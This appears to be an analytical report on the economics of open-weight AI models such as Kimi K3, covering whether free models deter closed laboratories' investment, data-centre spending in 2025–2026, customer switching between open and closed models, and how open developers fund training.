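Zhang and colleagues estimated how customers on OpenRouter choose between models, and the results resemble the escape story. They considered a developer that has 27% of revenue and is level with its main rivals. Its share would rise to 46% if it moved ahead by 0.3 standard deviations of capability, about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate, and drop to 14% if it fell behind by the same amount. Because the developer gains more from moving ahead than it loses from falling behind, it does best when rivals are keeping pace either to jump ahead or to drop back and save the money. In their simulations, a firm slightly ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier, while one slightly behind invests almost nothing.

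The capability gap between the best open and closed models roughly halved over the period they studied. In their model, this would raise the open-weight share of the market from 19% to 39%. If every closed developer then stopped improving, each would lose customers to open weights about twice as fast as before. A narrower gap makes any single model less valuable, but it also increases what a developer loses by stopping, so the calculation doesn't settle whether total investment would fall.

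Two other models seem to contradict each other about the effect of competition between developers. In *Power Couple?* (2026), which is mainly about AI's demand for renewable energy, a dominant developer has the strongest incentive to expand its computing power, and competition weakens that incentive. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that adding laboratories leads each one to put a larger share of its computing power into research on more capable models. The share is 11% with two laboratories, 50% with three, and 95%, the maximum the model allows, with four.

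Both can be right, because they address different questions. *Power Couple?* examines how much computing power a developer wants, given what it can earn from it. Gan takes the supply as given and examines how much goes to research rather than customers when arriving first improves a laboratory's chance of winning a large prize. Competition could reduce total investment in data centres while leading each laboratory to use a larger share of its computing power for research. Ball would then be right about capital spending but wrong, at least for a while, to call the result "decelerationist".

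### What Taylor's model leaves out

Taylor assumed a single closed developer and acknowledged that this was a simplification. Two companies with identical models would keep undercutting each other until almost no profit was left. Real models differ enough that each developer can profit from the tasks its model does best, so Taylor thought it reasonable to treat each speciality as a small monopoly.

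Where closed rivals compete directly, an open model may change very little. If a rival charges $2 a day for a model worth $13 a day to its customers, they already come out $11 ahead. That is more than the $10 they get from the free model, so publishing it doesn't affect anyone's price. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models from other companies took four fifths of the revenue share that a frontier version lost, but those companies include closed rivals as well as open ones. A closed laboratory's thin margins may therefore be partly due to closed rivals, and not only to open developers such as Moonshot.

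Taylor also left out the cost of running models. An open model worth $10 a day that costs $3 a day to run leaves the customer only $7 better off, so a closed developer can charge $3 more than in the example. If its own model also costs $3 to run, its profit is the same as in the example. Running costs change that profit when they differ between the two models, as when the open model is slower or uses more tokens to finish the same job. Users of open models still need chips, so lower profits at OpenAI would not necessarily reduce overall spending on data centres.

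The best model may also be worth far more than its lead in test scores suggests. For much of his work, thezvi would pay ten times as much for Fable or Sol as for the previous generation. For someone who relies on a model's judgement all day, avoiding a few mistakes may be worth more than the subscription. The steeper *f* is near the frontier, the less a model several months behind can limit the leaders' prices.

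Customers also pay for things that don't come with a weights file. Taboga lists the software around the model, connections to company data, reliable service and a supplier they can hold to a contract. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a business that gets better at adapting one developer's model with use, which gives it a reason to stay when a competitor appears. If the business can take that experience to another model, the first developer finds it harder to keep the customer.

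Prices on OpenRouter show how large this premium can be. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic at an average of $1.86 per million tokens. Open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Customer loyalty slows the fall in prices, but customers switch when the savings are large enough. Taboga also cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

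*Open-source communism*, a reply to Ball, extends his point by comparing weights to programming languages. Google gives away its language Dart and profits from what developers build around it, and the post predicts that American laboratories will prosper from their tools in the same way. The comparison helps explain why customers might stay, but it applies less well to investment, because a programming language costs very little next to a frontier training run and Google can pay for Dart out of its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on revenue from their current models to pay for the next ones.

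Open releases can reduce the cost of an upgrade as well as the revenue from it. Moonshot's attention mechanism, the part of K3 that relates each piece of text to the rest, belongs to a line of designs that academics published in 2024. Alibaba and Nvidia have built related designs into recent models, according to Interconnects. In the worked example, a saving of a fifth would be just enough to make the cancelled upgrade worthwhile, since its cost would fall from $1.8 billion to $1.44 billion, slightly below its gain of $1.45 billion. Shared research might therefore reduce the cost of each step, which is another way the frontier could advance without a matching rise in capital spending.

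Some readers objected that companies respond to incentives more slowly than Taylor's model implies. Founders of AI companies tend to be unusually confident that they will succeed, so the prospect of low profits may take years to discourage them. In the meantime, a strong open model gives them a reason to hurry. A cautious laboratory, unlike a purely commercial one, might also be content to sell its current model and hold back the next, until a free competitor took its customers and forced it to race or go bankrupt.

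Governments are the largest omission from the argument that free models reduce investment, because they may want a powerful model for reasons unrelated to sales. A government that believed it was hopelessly behind might not try to compete. If its researchers could study an open model close to the frontier, catching up would look possible, and it might decide to spend heavily for military or economic advantage. Low profit margins would not deter it, though it would have to use public money.

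Taylor also assumes that the open model is released on a given day, but its developer can decide not to release it. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a choice on a scale from 0 to 1, which each developer makes based on its revenue and other companies' reactions. If free models make it harder to earn money from models in general, they may eventually discourage their own developers too.

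Most of these omissions weaken the deterrent effect, and overconfident founders and ambitious governments could reverse it for a time. Taylor's basic result still looks right for an ordinary company that has to earn back its costs, when an open model arrives soon and does most of what the next closed model will do. Ball's claim is plausible as a tendency, but we can't tell from the argument alone whether it is strong enough to reduce total spending.

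### Whether slower investment would be good

Lambert called the result "a net good for society" and welcomed the extra time that a slower frontier would give people. Meanwhile, ordinary businesses could adapt cheap models to their own work, which he expects to happen slowly but bring large benefits. He qualified this by saying that the ability to customise an open model might stop mattering if closed models got too far ahead, and that he wants American companies to keep making the best models.

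Gan makes the clearest formal case for slowing down. In his model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can do the work of a machine-learning engineer to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. Gan took the 75% as an assumption from a published scenario rather than estimating it, and also reports results for 25%.

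Gan finds that open source could have the same effect as the common rule if every laboratory published its findings on capabilities at once. No laboratory could then get ahead by hurrying, and each would bear the full danger its own research added. Gan notes that actual releases differ from this because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever anyone publishes. The difference is especially large for K3, because Moonshot published its work while the leaders kept theirs private, so OpenAI and Anthropic could still race each other for the prize.

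A release like K3 could still slow that race by making winning less valuable. In Gan's model, though, this works only if winning loses value relative to coming second. If free models halved what every laboratory could earn, whether it won or lost, the laboratories would race just as fast, because the reward for speed and what they stood to lose in a catastrophe would both halve.

The benefit of delay also depends on how people use the extra time. Gan assumes that safety research continues while capabilities advance more slowly, so researchers know more about controlling each new level of capability when it arrives. Without that added knowledge, the laboratories he describes would gain nothing by waiting and would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. Lambert similarly assumes that society will make use of the delay. Open-weight competition does not ensure either, and a laboratory with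 thinner profit margins might cut safety research first.

Economists who leave out the risk of catastrophe can reach the opposite conclusion, that developers invest too little from society's point of view. When a developer improves its model, it takes some profit from rivals, which is no gain to society, and gives customers some benefits it cannot charge for. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken from rivals is about 74% of the value of those uncharged benefits. As open models catch up, the figure falls to 51% and the shortfall in investment grows. Their calculation includes the value of better models to the businesses that use them, but not the risk of catastrophe. Gan includes that risk but leaves out what customers would lose by waiting.

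*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term bond markets move in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models. Investors might expect open models to bring more growth, more existential risk, or more investment by ordinary companies, but the bond data do not show which explanation is right.

Whether the slowdown is welcome also depends on its cause, which is that open-weight models reduce the leaders' profits by following closely behind them. Suppose a closed model would have appeared in January and an open equivalent in July. Stronger open competition delays the closed model to February but also cuts the gap to three months, so the open version arrives in May. This helps if the main worry is what a laboratory might do with its most powerful system, because that system arrives a month later. But criminals get the open model two months sooner, and defenders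 who use the closed model to prepare have three months instead of six.

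## Whether spending on computing power fell

Kimi K3's weights are free, but running the model still requires buying or renting chips. This is the main objection to Dean Ball's claim that open-weight models deter capital spending. A customer who switches from Claude to K3 still needs a data centre, and if K3's lower price leads other people to use more AI, demand for data centres will rise. Spending on data centres rose steeply after the releases of DeepSeek R1 and K3. But it might have risen even faster without those releases, and most of the money comes from cloud companies, not from the AI laboratories whose profits are threatened by free models.

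### What it costs to run a free model

The business writer Ben Thompson made this objection a few days after K3's launch, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* Companies that use published weights avoid the fixed cost of developing a model, but they still have to pay for running it, and that cost grows with every answer. In Thompson's example, a company that spends 50 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue needs $50 million of computing to bring in $100 million, whether it trained the model or downloaded it.

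K3 is only slightly cheaper to use than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its listed prices were 40% to 50% lower, but it needed more tokens to finish the same work. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task and Sol $1.04, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.80. K3's saving over Sol was therefore about 10%, compared with the 29% that Taboga reported for the whole index.

Smaller open models can be far cheaper. Tunguz (2026), an investor, compared prices in July and found that the median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

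Thompson expects running costs to decide who makes money. Where several models can do a job equally well, customers won't pay more for one than for another, and the price settles near the cost of the most expensive supplier they still need. He imagines three suppliers that can each produce ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and customers who want 25 units at $20. The first supplier earns $10 a unit, the second $5 and the third nothing. The first would profit from adding capacity and taking the third's customers. A free model could therefore give a company with efficient data centres a reason to build more of them.

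Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably have some of the lowest costs for frontier work, because they run their models at large scale and use fewer tokens per answer. He attributes their high prices to a shortage of computing power and doubts that Chinese models cost less to run. These are informed guesses, not measurements. The shortage is fairly clear, since Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3.

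### When cheaper AI means more spending

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Many people expect more efficient AI to increase the use of computing power in the same way, which they call the Jevons effect.

Total spending is price multiplied by use, so after the price falls by a fraction *d*, spending rises only if use grows to more than 1/(1 − *d*) times its old level. To keep spending level, use must grow by 25% after a 20% price cut, double after a 50% cut, and grow tenfold after a 90% cut.

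In 2026, AI use grew far more than enough to offset falling prices. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November, so spending would have stayed level if customers had bought 6.25 times as many tokens. They bought 52 times as many, and spending rose to 8.4 times its January level, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The software company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, for developers who build AI into their products. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that use grew 59% in July, far more than the 16% needed to offset the price drop, and that spending grew 37%.

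The lower price may not have caused much of this growth. Use of the gateway had already grown 29% in June, when the price was flat, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). July's price drop also came entirely from customers moving to cheaper models. If they had kept June's mix of models, the average price would hardly have changed.

The mix of tokens also changed over the year. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went from 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. Agents repeatedly send the model the same files and instructions. A token the host has already stored costs about an eighth as much as a new one, so this repetition lowers the average price even if nobody cuts prices. Since early October, spending on OpenRouter has not kept pace with use, possibly because customers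 have begun to watch their costs.

Even a clean test of the Jevons effect on customers' spending would not settle what happens to chips. Demand for chips depends on how much computing people use, not on how much they pay for it, and the two can move in opposite directions. Take again a closed model that charges $10 for a job that costs $4 to run, and suppose that customers buy 100 jobs. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

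| Model | Price per job | Computing per job | Jobs | Customers pay | Spent on computing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | $10 | $4 | 100 | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |
| Open, equally costly to run | $5 | $4 | 150 | $750 | $600 | $150 |
| Open, much smaller | $1.25 | $1 | 300 | $375 | $300 | $75 |

If every customer moves to the open model that costs as much to run as the closed one, they pay less in total but use 50% more computing. Chipmakers gain, and the closed developer loses $600 it could have put into its next model. In that case, the objection about chips and Lambert's worry about laboratories' profits are both correct. The smaller model needs a quarter as much computing for each job, so use would have to quadruple to keep the same number of chips busy. In the table, use only triples, so demand for chips falls.

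### After DeepSeek R1

Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, in the sell-off that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. Many investors had read that DeepSeek trained a model for about $6 million. As thezvi pointed out, that figure covered only the computing for one training run, but people were comparing it with the entire budgets of American laboratories. He added that anyone who wanted to run R1 would have to buy chips.

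The companies that buy the most chips did not cut their spending plans. Meta had announced on 24 January, after R1's release but before the crash, that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and it kept to that plan. Microsoft kept to the roughly $80 billion it had planned for AI data centres in its financial year to June. In the first week of February, Alphabet announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. These plans add up to roughly $320 billion, and the four companies went on to spend about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The two totals don't cover exactly the same period because of Microsoft's financial year, but the companies clearly raised their plans during the year.

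Demand for chips did not fall in 2025, despite fears that cheaper training would reduce it. R1 probably added to demand, because a reasoning model needs more computing power for each answer. The Decoder attributes part of the growth in demand after R1's release to DeepSeek's own models.

The year provides much weaker evidence on whether free models deter investment by taking the laboratories' profits, because those models had taken very little. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models still received over 95% of the revenue that passed through OpenRouter. With less than 5% of that revenue, open models are unlikely to have deterred many investors from backing OpenAI. K3 and the other open models of 2026 are a better test of whether lost profits reduce investment.

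### After Kimi K3

The Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4% the day after Moonshot announced K3. In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone), Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data said that K3 might cause a larger shock than R1 because "we've built a whole lot more" since then. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reported that K3 had revived doubts about America's expensive approach to AI, but that analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising.

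The analysts were right, at least for the rest of 2026. *As AI spend continues to soar* (Shaw, 2026) found no cut in spending in the first company results after K3. At the end of October, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all intended to keep spending heavily on data centres and chips. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had raised their spending forecasts again.

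By then Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to company results and calls cited in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together that is as much as $740 billion, about 80% more than the same companies spent in 2025. SpaceX, which owns the laboratory xAI, planned to spend up to $88 billion more. Other totals differ because they count different things. A July estimate by the data company FactSet put the year's spending by the largest cloud companies near $800 billion, including leases and customers' prepayments (EconoTimes, *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision*, 2026).

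Chip sales rose as well. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centres. The quarter covered August to October, the first three months in which anyone could download K3.

Forecasts for 2027 also did not appear to fall. The day after K3's announcement, Ji and Pedone cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that the largest technology companies might spend over $1 trillion in 2027. In late October, Reuters reported that the bank still expected spending on AI infrastructure to pass $1 trillion that year. The two forecasts may not cover the same companies, but there is no sign that K3 led the bank to expect less spending. Comparing the forecasts gives better evidence than the rise in total spending, because the July forecast already included the growth expected without K3.

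The laboratories' revenue grew too. The investment firm Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that by September businesses were spending $177 billion a year on using AI, as opposed to developing it, up from $33 billion a year earlier. The leading laboratories' share of this spending rose from 50% to 69%. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese account of Menlo's report, puts the combined figure for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at $122.7 billion, more than seven times the 2025 figure implied by those shares. But Google's share of business spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9%, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%.

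Anthropic, a closed developer, also went ahead with its initial public offering despite competition from K3, and Menlo Ventures, one of its investors, has congratulated it. In July Tunguz wrote that the company was about to report its first profitable quarter. Anthropic might have raised more without K3, but its listing counts against any claim that free models had made investors unwilling to back a closed developer.

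### Cash and debt

Investors did become much more nervous in the autumn. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, was on course to lose over $2 trillion in value in October. Alphabet's shares had their largest one-day percentage fall on record after the company reported disappointing search advertising and a much faster loss of cash. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, all of the five big spenders except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that their operations brought in less cash than they spent on buildings and equipment.

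Companies that spend more cash than they take in have to find the rest elsewhere. Meta planned to raise a record $97.5 billion, and Microsoft was reportedly preparing to borrow about $25 billion through its first American bond sale of this kind in more than nine years. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In late November the Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system.

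Reporters attributed the October losses to rising costs, slow returns, search advertising and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel, not to open-weight models. But the new dependence on borrowing matters for Ball's claim, because a company that borrows has to persuade lenders that customers will pay for the computing power. In early 2025, Alphabet and Meta could pay for data centres from advertising profits, so they could ignore the stock market's reaction to R1. Menlo estimated that businesses were spending $177 billion a year on AI, less than a quarter of what the four largest companies planned to invest in 2026. Consumers pay for AI too, and data centres last for years, but lenders who began to expect low prices for AI could withhold much of the money. How the companies responded in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a similar shock in 2027.

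### How far customers have switched

Open models' share of the tokens customers use has grown quickly, but their share of spending has grown much more slowly. On Vercel's gateway, open models rose from 7% of tokens in December 2025 to a majority in August (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*), but they received only 14% of spending in August (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). On Databricks, a platform that large companies use to manage data and build AI tools, open models' share quadrupled from 7.3% in July (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

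| Sample | Date | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| US businesses (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | No figure |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 73% to 78% | Just over 25% |

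The shares of tokens differ so much mainly because the customers differ. According to Frank Nagle, one of the two economists who studied OpenRouter in 2025, people choose it because they want to swap between models (Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). OpenRouter was also a small part of the market in late 2025. It handled about 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI alone processed about 8.6 trillion for developers, according to a16z's *State of AI*. OpenRouter has grown enormously since, but the company says it isn't the whole market.

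Vercel's customers are mostly building software, and a few heavy users can dominate the total. In June, open models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running one, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so its figures exclude any discounts. It counts only four developers as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu), which leaves out Meta's and Alibaba's models.

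Menlo's figures come closest to describing American business as a whole. They rest largely on a September survey of 400 people who decide on AI purchases and together control more than $4 billion of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the answer, but its numbers are consistent with each other. Open models cost businesses about $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, so open models' 19% share of tokens works out to about 4% of spending. Open models' token use grew 22.5-fold in a year, but closed models' use still grew 12.1-fold.

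All these samples leave out the tokens that companies generate on their own machines, which nobody can count and which may be a large part of companies' use of open models. The OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks samples also leave out ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which account for a large part of the use of closed models.

K3 seems to have been one of the first open models to attract a noticeable amount of spending. On Vercel's gateway, open models' share of spending stayed below 4% from April to June, then rose to 8.6% in July. K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek, accounted for the whole increase. By September, 61% of American businesses' spending on open models went to Kimi models, according to Guancha (观察者网).

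Vercel describes the demand for K3 as "new rather than diverted", which would mean that K3 took little business from other models, but its evidence is weak. Use of older Kimi models fell only slightly when K3 arrived, but that doesn't show whether customers would otherwise have used Claude or Gemini. The four largest closed laboratories' share of spending fell to 89% in July, after at least 93% in each of the previous seven months, and Google accounted for most of the drop. Even if K3 diverted some spending from the four laboratories, they still took in over a fifth more than in June because total spending rose 37%.

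### Why customers still pay for closed models

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers lose by staying with closed models. For each closed model on OpenRouter, they looked for an open one that was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimate that if every customer with such an alternative had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%, saving about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. Because customers passed up such large savings, Nagle and Yue conclude that customers care about more than price and benchmark scores. They suggest that the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands, and reluctance to use foreign models may also matter, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

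Another possibility is that benchmarks don't measure some differences that customers notice. Vercel's data suggest this. Customers of its gateway can switch models by changing one line of code, yet in July Anthropic still received 65% of their spending for 30% of the tokens. Its tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other laboratories. When Claude Fable 5 returned that month after a three-week suspension, its use quickly recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it had never used it before. So even users of the most expensive models switch easily, and many still choose to pay Anthropic's prices.

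Companies increasingly buy both open and closed models. Gillin found that they were matching the model to the task and still using frontier models. Dhruv Amin, who co-founded a company that helps people build apps, compared using a frontier model for routine work to "chartering a jet to cross the street". This explains why open models can process most of the tokens on a platform while most of the spending goes to closed ones.

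Closed laboratories might not keep their current share of spending. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries. At Menlo's prices, and if queries to open and closed models were equally long, closed laboratories would then receive only about 22% of spending. Their share could be larger if the remaining 5% were long, difficult jobs that customers would pay a lot for. But prices are already falling. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell another 23.2% in August, bringing the two-month drop to about a third.

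### What spending would have been otherwise

The record is strong evidence against a simple version of Ball's claim, in which a strong free model appears and spending on data centres falls. But it doesn't show whether spending would have been higher without open-weight models. Suppose that without them, the four largest companies would have planned to spend $800 billion in 2026. They actually planned $740 billion, so open models would have reduced the total by $60 billion, even though spending rose by about 80%. If the companies would have planned only $700 billion, open models would have added $40 billion.

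Any effect on spending would also take time to appear, because data centres take years to plan and build, and companies reserve chips and electricity long in advance. Much of what Nvidia delivered between August and October must have been ordered before K3 existed. A company that lost confidence in July would probably have finished the buildings it had started and cancelled later ones, so the effect would show up in 2027 or 2028. Raised forecasts are better evidence than deliveries, but they may partly reflect higher prices for work already under way.

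Capital spending by cloud companies is also a poor measure of closed laboratories' ability to pay for their next models, which is what Lambert had in mind. Amazon can use a data centre to train Claude, to serve Claude, to run K3 for somebody else, or to host online shops. Thompson notes that Meta and SpaceX, whose models are in less demand, have been selling computing power to Anthropic. Their data centres still count in full as capital spending, even if their own laboratories train less.

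A rough calculation shows how easily the totals could hide an effect on training. Businesses were using about 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month from open models in September, according to 观察者网. If they had bought all of these from closed laboratories at $0.70 per million, they would have paid

2.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> million tokens × $0.70 × 12 months ≈ $24 billion a year.

The actual loss of sales is surely much smaller, because few customers would have bought as many tokens at more than five times the price. But this ceiling leaves out the revenue closed laboratories lose by cutting their own prices to compete. A 10% price cut would reduce their $122.7 billion of revenue by about $12 billion if they sold no more as a result.

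A loss of $24 billion would be about 3% of the $740 billion in planned capital spending, too little to distinguish from the ordinary growth and revisions of such plans. But it would be almost a quarter of the amount spent on developing models, which is about $104 billion based on Menlo Ventures' estimate that each dollar spent brings in $1.70 of revenue. Free models could therefore noticeably reduce how much training the laboratories can afford while barely changing the total that cloud companies invest.

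Better data could distinguish between these possibilities. The most useful would be each laboratory's quarterly computing bill, divided between training, research and serving customers. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts, though it may not break down its costs in this much detail. Cloud companies' records of when they ordered chips, and which orders they delayed or cancelled after a strong open release, would address the timing problem. Chip purchases by independent hosting providers would show how much demand had moved to them.

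OpenRouter and Vercel already hold some of the data researchers need to measure how many sales open models divert from closed ones. Researchers could check whether customers who adopted K3 in August then spent less on Claude and GPT models than similar customers who didn't. They could also compare kinds of work, because open models came close to the leaders at ordinary programming in 2026 but stayed further behind on long cyber tasks. If competition from free models deters investment, the closed laboratories should since have cut investment in ordinary programming more than in long cyber tasks.

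## Who pays to train models that are given away

Free models can keep competing with closed ones only if somebody keeps paying to train them. Developers earn nothing when people download the weights, and they have to pay for a successor because customers switch to newer models within months. The money comes from selling access to the model, selling other products that people use with it, investors and governments. Most developers rely on more than one of these sources.

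### Selling access to a model that others can copy

Moonshot AI sells subscriptions to Kimi and charges programmers for each token they use. Its annual recurring revenue, roughly what its current customers would pay over a year, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). That was before Kimi K3 brought in more customers than Moonshot could serve.

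Publishing the weights threatens this business, because a host that paid nothing for training can charge less than Moonshot. Moonshot responded with a stricter licence for K3. Willison noted that the K2 licence of July 2025 only required very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2". A company that hosts K3 needs an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over twelve months, including revenue unrelated to K3. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

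Moonshot is asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements, according to a Reuters report relayed by the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported in September that Moonshot was also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

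A share of revenue works like a royalty. A host that spends $4 on computing for a job could charge $4 if the model were free, but it has to charge at least $5.71 if 30% of the revenue goes to Moonshot. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. First-day prices are weak evidence, but K3 probably puts less pressure on closed developers' prices than a model that anyone could resell without paying its developer.

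The royalty could be worth a lot to Moonshot. Menlo Ventures' figures imply that in September American businesses were spending about $4.5 billion a year on open models, 61% of it on Kimi. If all the Kimi spending had gone through hosts that paid the full 30%, Moonshot would have received about $830 million a year, nearly three times its recurring revenue in June. The true figure is surely lower, since small hosts are exempt and large ones can bargain, but the arrangement still lets Moonshot earn money from machines it could not have bought itself.

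### Selling chips and cloud services

A company can also profit from a free model by selling what people need to run it. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Nvidia's chips are a complement to every open-weight model, so Nvidia can afford to give away its Nemotron models. Spending $1 billion a year on them would take about 0.2% of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

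Alibaba has a similar reason to publish its Qwen models, because it rents out computing power through Alibaba Cloud. But it also sells access to models, which gives it a reason to keep weights closed. It kept Qwen 3 Max closed. In January 2026, Chinese media described an internal dispute in which the technical team wanted to publish all the weights while management cared more about revenue from access. Cheung and Wang say the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. In July, days after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba promised open weights for Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba also stands to gain from the success of Moonshot's Kimi models, because it is an investor in the company.

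But cloud companies can also profit from models they didn't train. The website BestHub links the stricter licence on MiniMax's M2.7 to cheap programming subscriptions that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine had built on open models. These subscriptions undercut developers who had hoped to publish their weights and earn money from their own service. Cloud revenue therefore dependably funds Alibaba's models, but a company like MiniMax receives some of it only if its licence requires cloud companies to pay.

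### Investors who pay in advance

American start-ups that publish large models depend mostly on venture capital. Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token (Dubach, 2026, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*). Nathan Lambert, who started the ATOM Project in 2025 to campaign for American open models, thought Inkling was strong but not at the level of Kimi K3. Reflection AI attracted investors before it had an open model to show. In November 2025, the ATOM Project listed Reflection's model as "TBD" and joked that it would believe in any company that could persuade someone it was worth $2 billion.

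Venture capital can pay for a first model, and perhaps a second, but investors eventually want a profit. According to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*, they are unlikely to get one from a product that is free to everyone, and most American money will probably keep going to closed models until someone finds a new business model.

Investors in China have been more willing to take the risk. In September they valued Moonshot at $50 billion and DeepSeek at about $74 billion, while Zhipu, which was already listed, had a market value of $66 billion. Moonshot's valuation was about 167 times its recurring revenue in June. K3 must have raised that revenue by September, but the valuation still makes sense only if investors expect revenue to grow many times over.

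Moonshot has filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong and hopes to raise $3 billion. It was also considering a second listing in Shanghai, partly because it needs cash, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026). A listing would bring in money for training, but new shareholders might ask why Moonshot gives its best product away.

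### What the Chinese state contributes

According to the report by the two House committees, leading Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. For example, the state-owned phone company China Mobile joined a funding round in May that raised more than $2 billion for Moonshot. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, adds that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each put millions into open-source AI. Beijing also subsidises customers who pay to use Chinese models.

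Luong also reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half, but the saving is small compared with the cost of renting chips. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, power costs about 11 cents an hour. The chip might rent for $2 an hour, so halving the power bill would save less than 3% of the rent. Data centres in those regions were also running at only 20% to 30% of capacity, which suggests that cheap power was not developers' main constraint.

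Even with state support, Chinese developers have much smaller budgets than American ones. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion, which is less than a third of the American figure. Without state support, some of these developers might be smaller or charge more, but the known amounts are not evidence that the state pays for most of their training.

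### Why Chinese developers publish

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money by selling access to it. He also said that a Chinese company had to release open models to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An American bank may refuse to send its data to Beijing, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines.

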